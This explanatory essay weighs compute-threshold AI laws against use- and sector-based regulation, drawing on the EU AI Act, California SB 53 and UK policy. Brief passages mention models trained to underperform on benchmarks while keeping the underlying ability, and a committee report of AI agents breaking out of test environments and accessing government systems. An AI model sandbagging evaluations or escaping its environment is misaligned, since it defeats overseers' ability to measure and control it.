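# Whether uniform AI rules such as compute thresholds fit differing deployment contexts

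## What a uniform AI rule is, and which laws use one

A uniform AI rule applies the same trigger or the same duties to every system it covers, regardless of use, sector or place. A context-sensitive rule bases the duties on what a system does, who runs it and in what setting. The best-known uniform rule is the compute threshold, which gives a developer extra legal duties once training a model has taken more than a stated amount of computation. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have enacted compute thresholds. These all target general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into their own products.

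The same model can draft emails, sort job applications, answer patients' questions and search software for security holes. Legislators have therefore had to choose whether to regulate the model, each use of it, or both, and their choices differ.

### Three senses of "uniform"

The word covers at least three separate ideas, and people often carry an argument against one of them over to the others.

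The narrowest form of uniform AI rule applies one trigger to all models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a clear example. Its text, which the online AI law archive AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish the intended uses of each new frontier model, but its duties are the same whatever uses it lists. If the same model runs a homework chatbot and an agent that administers company networks, the developer has the same obligations for both.

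People also use "uniform" to mean one text for all jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act applies in all 27 member states. In the United States, states have achieved the same effect by copying one another's laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the threshold definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws as "materially identical". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty's (2026) report on the Illinois signing.

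A law can be uniform in one of these senses and not in another. The EU Act has one text for 27 countries, but much of that text varies the duties by use. Evidence that a compute threshold catches weak models is an argument against that threshold, but it doesn't settle whether hospitals and banks should have different duties. Even if they should, it doesn't follow that France and Poland need different laws.

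### How to count training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The abbreviation makes this total easy to mistake for a speed. For example, the English translation of the South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the country's threshold in operations per second, which would describe a data center rather than a model.

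A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer makes a forward pass, working out the model's prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). It then makes a backward pass to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much. Two plus four is six, hence the usual estimate:

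training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives this formula for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. Take an older dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

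Other models are sparse: for each token only part of the network does any work, so the estimate should count only the active parameters. An older sparse model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens comes to:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The first total is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the American threshold of 10^26. The second is about a third of the EU threshold. The first model would therefore trigger extra duties under EU law but not under California law, and the second would trigger them under neither. The two training runs used almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the elevenfold gap between the totals comes from the number of parameters used for each token, and neither total measures what the model can do.

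A developer can also calculate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips reached. The Commission gives the example of an image generator whose training took 200,000 chip-hours. Each chip had a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and ran at half of it, so the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

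Which computing counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. The Commission wants developers to include the computing they use to generate private synthetic training data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Safety tests do not count, and neither do failed experiments that yield only lessons for the researchers. The estimate has to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may be above or below the EU threshold. The American state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. None of these laws counts inference compute, the computation a finished model uses each time it answers or acts for a user.

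### Which laws set a threshold, and what follows from crossing it

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which required developers above it to report to the federal government on their training runs and safety tests. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from a technology-policy think tank, notes that no model on the market had reached that level when the order came out. Grok 3 became the first to pass it, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order by then, but California adopted the same figure in September 2025. New York followed in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois did so in July 2026. South Korea's ministry cited the "U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard" when it proposed the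 same figure.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, which covers many more models. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above that level by June 2025.

South Korea's rule adds two conditions to the compute threshold. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) describes both conditions and the duties.

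| Law | Trigger | What follows from crossing it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Center for Data Innovation, for the threshold |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP; a presumption the developer may rebut | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | European Commission |
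| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents. Above $500 million revenue: also publish and follow a safety framework and summarize risk assessments | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as California | Same two tiers, with faster incident reports | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same two tiers, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers from 2028 | Latham & Watkins |
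| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, and cutting-edge technology, and a likely wide impact on fundamental rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life; run a risk-management system; submit the results to the ministry | Shin & Kim |

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to belong to the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which is reserved for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing before they start a large training run, so this duty can arise before the model exists.

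When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model does not belong in the class. It must prove, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" shifts as the best models improve. The Commission will not exempt a model because it has safeguards such as filters, since these are a way of meeting the duties. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. They lapse if the Commission accepts it, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

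The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act's criteria for this include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The EU trigger is therefore a uniform starting point, and individual decisions can include or exclude particular models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

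SB 53 classifies any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, and it has no procedure for rebutting that classification. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide on deployment and protect the model from theft. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

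SB 53 addresses a narrow category of risk. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a biased hiring tool, regardless of how many applicants it rejects.

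New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* recounts, and signed the final version in March 2026. The amendment dropped a clause on distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs) and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The final text exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research, so even a close copy of a uniform rule makes some allowance for who is training the model. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its safety-framework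 and audit duties start a year later.

South Korea's rule uses the same compute threshold as the American one, 10^26 FLOP, but adds two other criteria. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a model must meet all three before the safety duties apply. In January 2026 the government believed that no model did, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Grok 3 had passed 10^26 FLOP almost a year earlier, which suggests that the two added criteria, rather than the compute threshold, were keeping models out.

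### The EU Act's second layer

The compute threshold was a late addition to the EU Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the result as two layers, one regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and the other regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

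The AI Act's rules for AI systems depend on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the top level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, the next level, carry strict duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in robotic surgery. Limited-risk systems mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and the Act sets no rules for the rest. Most of the rules for systems do not yet apply. After delays in writing the technical standards, an amending regulation of 2026 postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

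Both layers can apply to one product. Suppose a software firm builds a CV sorter on the 405-billion-parameter model from the calculation above. The model's developer owes the systemic-risk duties because training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm that sells the sorter will owe the high-risk duties because the product helps decide who gets hired. If the firm switches to the smaller model, the systemic-risk duties no longer apply, though the lighter documentation duties for all general-purpose models still do. The firm's high-risk duties stay the same. If someone uses the larger model to write birthday poems, the developer's duties do not change and nobody owes the high-risk duties.

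South Korea's Act also has a use-based layer, which covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, health care, transport, hiring and lending. The three American statutes have no such layer. The Center for Data Innovation points out that US rules on discrimination and misuse of personal data are in separate laws that apply to how people use a system. SB 53 is therefore comparable to only one of the EU Act's two layers.

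### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any rule that uses a simple marker in place of what legislators care about will cover some cases that do not need the rule (over-inclusion) and miss some that do (under-inclusion).

The EU guidelines contain a clear example of over-inclusion. The Commission uses a lower compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator that a model which produces language, images or video is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets this test, since it produces text and used ten times that much compute. Applied mechanically, the test would put a transcription tool under rules meant for models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission avoids this by looking at what the model can do and treating it as out of scope because it can only transcribe speech, but that requires a judgment the number was supposed to make unnecessary.

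California's legislature gave an example of under-inclusion in the findings of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. If a model trained with a total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP turned out to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, its training compute would be a thirtieth of the threshold. If the model caused a serious incident, the statute would encourage but not require its developer to report the incident.

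Unless compute tracks danger perfectly, raising a threshold exempts more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Rules based on use involve the same trade-off. A list of sensitive sectors can cover a trivial scheduling tool in a hospital and miss a harmful application that nobody thought to list. South Korean guidance tries to reduce the number of harmless systems covered by adding a second test after the list. According to Eichen, a system in a listed field generally does not count as high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, though other criteria apply in some fields, such as medical devices.

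The two errors also hurt different people. A developer covered needlessly pays for audits and paperwork, and its customers may pay more or wait longer. When a rule fails to cover a dangerous model, the people hurt are those the model harms, and under the American statutes' definition that could be more than 50 people in one incident. How many unnecessary audits to accept to avoid missing one dangerous model depends on values as well as evidence, so people who agree on every fact about compute can still disagree about where to set the threshold.

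## The case for one rule triggered by training compute

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that when a regulator has to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, no other available number works better than training compute. They do not claim that compute is dangerous in itself or that it measures danger well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the argument most fully. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues), published in a law journal, reaches a similar view. A 2025 report by Erben, Negele and colleagues, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, applies the argument to the EU AI Act on behalf of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Lennart Heim co-wrote that report too, so the agreement between these works is less independent than it looks.

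### What a regulator gains from the number

The argument rests on a chain of correlations between training compute and risk. More training compute lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions) regularly enough that researchers describe the pattern with equations called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and more people rely on them, so their failures also do more harm. Heim and Koessler concede that these correlations are all loose and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

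Training compute is a crude proxy, but it can still be useful if dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying progress is smooth. Pistillo and colleagues answer that for many real tasks, people care about all-or-nothing success. If abilities do appear abruptly at new scales, nobody knows in advance which tests a model will pass, so it is sensible to look first at the largest training runs. This argument assumes that compute still tracks capability, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes that link as weakening as developers spend more on training models to reason.

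Training compute is easier to measure than a model's abilities, so a company will find it harder to dispute a compute estimate than a test score. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of compute estimates, one based on a model's parameters and the other on chip use, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That can matter for a model close to a threshold, but the European and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart, and most models are not close to either. Test scores are much less settled. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and researchers use several competing tests for the same ability. A low score may also mean only that the tester prompted the model poorly.

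Developers can also estimate training compute before training begins. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer typically plans its infrastructure 3 to 12 months before a large run, designs the model 1 to 3 months before, and commits the chips in the last two weeks. Training then takes another 2 to 6 months. They propose that the developer notify the regulator when it commits the chips, because by then the estimate is reliable and the developer has not yet spent most of the money. The regulator can use the following months to arrange its own testing, and the developer can protect the unfinished model from theft. A trigger based on the number of users would apply only after release, and one based on capability tests needs a model to test. The early notice mainly gives time to prepare, and Erben and colleagues admit that it contains little information about risk because there is no model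 yet.

Outsiders can in principle check how much training compute a developer reports. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could estimate the size of a training run from billing records without seeing the developer's code or data. Checking a claim about capability requires far more access. Erben and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of checking compute but find it difficult in practice. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, and the AI Act may not give the regulator a right to cloud records. Some developers also belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but a developer that had found a more efficient training method would look the same as one that had underreported its compute.

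Heim and Koessler add that a developer cannot easily evade a compute threshold by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can stay below a benchmark threshold by training its model to score badly on the benchmark while keeping the underlying ability. Better training methods and undercounting compute may make compute thresholds easier to evade over time.

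### Protection for small developers

Because compute costs money, a compute threshold also separates developers by their resources. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that chip rental for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A university group that cannot afford such a run can tell without legal advice that the duties do not apply to it.

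Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written after California's governor vetoed the frontier-model bill SB 1047 in 2024, argues that a compute threshold matters mainly because it exempts the models below it. If lawmakers drop the threshold and regulate dangerous capabilities directly, someone has to test every new model for those capabilities, which many startups, unlike the largest companies, cannot afford.

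That argument continued in 2026, when the AI researcher Yo Shavit defended the threshold as protection for small models and another researcher, Joshua Achiam, argued against it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the threshold on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. He put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times higher.

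Sacks objects to where the threshold is set, and several defenders of thresholds share that objection. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028.

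A fixed compute threshold protects small firms less each year. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million training run of 2024 would cost roughly $3 million by the end of 2026. More firms would cross the threshold, even though cheaper computation doesn't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous. SB 1047 would have addressed this by covering a new model above 10^26 operations only if the computation also cost more than $100 million.

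More efficient training methods, by contrast, let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall. Heim and Koessler leave open whether the threshold should go up or down. They note that society may also get better at coping with a given capability, for instance if defenders use AI to find security holes before attackers do, and a regulator could then safely raise the threshold.

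Erben and colleagues would stop using compute to track a fixed level of ability and use it only to find the current leaders, leaving other legal tools to deal with abilities that spread to smaller models. This approach is coherent and easier to administer, but it offers less protection than a law against catastrophic risk seems to offer. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after twenty better models come out. The threshold might also miss some of the leaders, since Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

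### A first filter

All three works qualify the case by saying that compute should trigger scrutiny but not determine which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler derive this from a general principle of regulation: the more crudely a measure indicates risk, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. More precise measures can carry heavier and more final duties.

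A single compute threshold can lead to different safeguards because the safeguards depend on test results. Suppose two companies each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Both must notify the regulator, test for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks. Tests show that the first model gives no useful help with weapons or cyberattacks, so its developer may relax the precautions it took during training. The second model gives expert help with a pathogen, so its developer must restrict access and guard the model much more closely.

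Other fields of law also use a simple threshold to decide what needs closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which does a thorough risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

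Heim and Koessler also say that most duties in a full system of AI law should not depend on compute. They would handle discrimination in hiring or education mainly through rules on those uses. They would apply copyright and privacy duties to general-purpose models of every size, and criminal law and liability for harm to everyone. They defend a uniform compute trigger for only one part of the law, so their position is consistent with the objection that a compute threshold does not distinguish a model used in a hospital from one used for homework.

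Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for specialized models such as AI tools for biology, because these need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. Pistillo and colleagues describe how MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. The candidates included known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that the model predicted to be at least as deadly.

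The enacted laws follow the first-filter idea to different degrees. Heim and Koessler think the EU Act mostly fits. Its duty to reduce systemic risks begins at the threshold, which could go further than they want, but they think its codes of practice can tie particular safeguards to test results. The Act's procedure for rebuttal also fits the idea. Under SB 53, compute does not determine the safeguards either, but the law has no rebuttal procedure, and officials cannot extend it to a small model that proves dangerous.

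This difference affects how well the defenders can answer their critics. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in a model's risk. Erben and colleagues take up her point that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and reply that the threshold does not have to be perfect because the Commission can designate a small model individually. This is a good answer for the EU, but California's regulators have no such power, so the state's threshold has to be right more often even though it rests on the same correlations.

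### One duty on the maker or thousands on the users

A separate argument for regulating the model is that products are built on it. A hazard in the model itself carries over to every one of those products, so dealing with it once, in the model, may cost less than dealing with it in each product.

Suppose 5,000 firms build products on one model, and a serious test of whether it can help make a biological weapon costs $200,000. If the law requires each firm to run the test, they would spend $1 billion in total to learn what the developer could learn by running it once. Most of the firms would also run it badly, because they lack the specialists and full access to the model. The developer can respond to a bad result by retraining the model or withdrawing it, while a firm that rents access can only stop using it.

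Heim and Koessler apply similar reasoning to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Requiring each firm to measure and report compute, and possibly repeat the evaluations, would be "extremely burdensome" and bring many more firms under the law. They would rather have the original developer test the model thoroughly, with fine-tuning and other enhancements applied, so that the results cover much of what users could later get the model to do.

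A single test by the developer saves work only for hazards that are much the same in every product. Whether a CV sorter unfairly rejects older applicants depends on the job, the applicant pool and what the employer does with the ranking. The model's developer knows none of this, so its test cannot replace the employer's own. In this case, 5,000 separate checks would not duplicate each other, because each would examine something different.

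Downstream firms can also add abilities that the developer never tested. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after the main training run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. They suggest that regulators might set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, which would cover more models and so weaken the protection for small developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that models whose weights anyone can download may warrant a lower threshold for some duties, since other people can train them further and the developer cannot take them back. The argument for putting the duty on the developer is strongest when the developer keeps control of the model.

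### Rules, standards and small numbers

Lawyers have a more general version of this debate, about whether to specify what the law requires in advance or leave it to later judgment. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometers per hour, is defined before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets much of its content later, when a court interprets it after a crash. Rules usually cost more to write because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand, while standards cost more to apply because drivers, police and judges have to work it out each time.

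It follows that rules pay where similar cases come up often. In symbols, let a rule cost R to write and r to apply to each case, and let a standard cost S and s. Over n cases the rule is cheaper when

n × (s − r) > R − S

If the rule costs $10 million more to write and saves $50,000 per case, it recovers that extra cost after 200 cases. The cases must also be alike. Otherwise, the legislature must either research and write many separate rules or accept one rule that often gives the wrong result.

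Frontier models look like a poor fit for a single rule. Epoch AI counted 33 models above the EU threshold as of June 2025, and Erben and colleagues want regulators to focus on even fewer. These models differ in what they can do, who can access them and how their developers safeguard them. With so few models and so much money behind each, a regulator could assess them individually. Legislators also didn't really work out the right threshold in advance. Those outside the EU copied the figure in the 2023 executive order, and one of Hooker's objections, as Erben and colleagues summarize it, is that neither that figure nor the EU's has a clear scientific justification. Copying made the rule easy to write, but without the research to support it, some models may end up on the wrong side of the threshold.

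The defenders' best reply is that this counts the wrong cases. Before anyone can examine the 33 models, someone has to decide that the rest do not need examining. That question comes up for every general-purpose model, and the answer is nearly always an easy no, because most models are far below the compute threshold. Transformer estimates that the alternative would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk. Under a standard, each small developer would have to judge whether its own model was dangerous enough to count, and might need legal advice to learn that it was not. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. This matters less for a large AI company, which already has lawyers.

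For the few models above the line, the EU's duties are closer to standards than to rules. "Assess and reduce systemic risks" is less specific than a speed limit, so codes of practice, evaluators and eventually courts have to work out what it requires. The EU Act therefore already uses a rule for the frequent and easy question of who is covered, and something like a standard for the rare and difficult question of what they must do. Kaplow's reasoning recommends roughly this division. The reply largely succeeds, provided that the models far below the line really are all harmless. If many small models became dangerous, sorting them by compute would still be easy, but it would often misclassify them.

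Kaplow gives the defenders only limited support, though. He separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A compute threshold is very simple, but it counts as a rule only because its content is fixed in advance. The EU's list of high-risk uses is also a rule, since a firm can check the list before it builds anything and see that it includes software for sorting CVs. Kaplow's case for deciding in advance therefore supports a list of uses as much as it supports a compute threshold.

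## The case for rules set by use and sector

Supporters of use-based rules point out that the same model output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. They believe employment law should govern hiring tools and medical-device law should govern diagnostic tools, regardless of which model a tool uses or how much compute went into training it.

### Why harm depends on use

The best-known defense of this view comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their argument, including a step they mention only in passing, runs roughly like this:

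1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on what people do with it.
2. The model and the company that made it usually can't see what people do with it.
3. The duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can recognize and prevent it most cheaply.
4. So most duties should fall on the people and institutions that put the model to use.

Phishing is their main example. A phishing email might tell someone that a deadline is close and ask them to click a link. The text itself isn't malicious, since the harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model can't access. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails, and marketing departments would lose a useful tool. An email scanner can check where the link goes, so it can block the attack and let the marketing through.

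The same thing happens with disinformation. Even if a developer trained a model to refuse every request for false text, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading social media posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones.

Some content is harmful however it is used, and they accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children. They first made another exception for sexual images made without a person's consent, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. They still think a developer may reasonably block all nude images, because society loses little when it does. This suggests that, in general, restricting a model makes sense when few people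 would miss what is blocked, and much less sense when the restriction would block emails or ordinary biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and think the argument is weaker for bias and accidents. Yet most of the laws that follow their reasoning cover biased or faulty decisions in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine. For these harms, the argument depends instead on how little the developer knows about the people affected, as with the CV sorter in the previous section.

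Developers can sometimes see how their models are used. A company that runs its model on its own servers can review hundreds of requests from one account, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say this makes misuse much easier to detect than from a single request. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, a duty that would apply whatever sector the host's customers work in.

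AI agents weaken the claim further. When an agent studies a target's social media, writes the email, builds the web page and takes over the account, it has most of the context that a model writing a single email lacks. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that red teams, who attack a system to find out what it can do, should watch for the automation of such a chain. By November 2026 the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. An attacker can still split a job among several accounts so that none of them shows the whole plan, but developers can now see more of how their models are used than they could when the essay came out.

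Deciding who can prevent harm most easily is also difficult, because the necessary knowledge and power are often split between organizations. An employer knows its applicants but usually doesn't know what data the model was trained on and cannot retrain it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the organizations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. The committee wants stricter rules for more dangerous uses and wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm, which will sometimes be the developer. A law can therefore base duties on how AI is used and still assign some of them to developers.

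*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that testing and training models for safety was not useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. They still disagree about how many harms should be addressed in the model and how many in the product or the place of use.

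### The British approach

Britain has gone further than most countries in basing AI policy on use. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, has a section headed "Regulating the use – not the technology". For example, it argues that regulators should not treat a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop the same way as a similar chatbot used as part of a medical diagnosis.

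The government also declined to label whole sectors as risky. Software that checks machinery for superficial scratches may be used in critical infrastructure, but its mistakes do little damage. Regulators would judge each application by its likely outcome and weigh the risk of using AI against what would be lost by not using it. A hospital can also harm patients by rejecting a good diagnostic tool, and a rule based only on the harms of AI will leave this out.

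The white paper created no new regulator or legal duties. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The UK government expected to add a legal duty later for regulators to take account of the principles, if experience showed a need. Its response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), kept the context-based approach.

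A drawback of this plan is that a company may have to follow several sets of rules at once. The white paper gives the example of an imaginary insurance company that wants to use AI to set prices and must satisfy data-protection, equality and financial rules. The government's remedy was joint guidance from the three regulators. It is much simpler for a developer to check a training run against a threshold of 10^26 operations.

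The approach has survived a change of governing party. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the regime was "primarily sector-led" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). When a member asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before release, he pointed to the legal conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He said that most other regulators check compliance afterwards, and that he had not seen any single analysis of where the gaps in AI regulation were.

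Ministers have since become less sure that existing law is enough. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who warned in September against assuming that the framework "will always be sufficient". The government had not announced an AI bill then. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that in December the government planned to seek international agreement on safeguards first, through its 2027 presidency of the G20.

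The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason for not legislating. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). This argument is about bargaining power and would apply equally if every harm came from the model itself. Britain's continued lack of a frontier-model law is therefore weak evidence that its ministers still accept the white paper's reasoning.

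### Three governments against binding rules for models

In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the governments of Italy, France and Germany opposed binding rules for foundation models, roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they argued that the Act should regulate applications because the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

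They proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which each developer would have to publish a model card, a document giving details such as the model's size, intended use, known limits and results from bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards and would make suspected violations public. Developers would face no sanctions at first, but if they repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the problem during an observation period, the EU could design a system of penalties.

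Industrial policy was part of the motive. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models in the final text. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* describes the three governments' position as a U-turn that made a compromise less likely.

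The proposal was less use-based than its opening principle, because every foundation model would need a card, whether it was used in a hospital or a video game. The three governments also opposed a two-tier system, so a small developer would have had the same duty as the largest one. This made their plan more uniform than a compute threshold, which exempts small models. Their clearest objection was to binding law with untested standards, which is a separate matter from whether the law should focus on uses. They lost on both tiers and binding law, since the final Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models and fines for breaking them.

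### California's rules on automated decisions

In 2025 California's privacy agency adopted binding, use-based regulations on automated decision-making technology, meaning technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They impose duties on a business when it uses such technology for a "significant decision" about someone's finances, housing, education, employment or health care.

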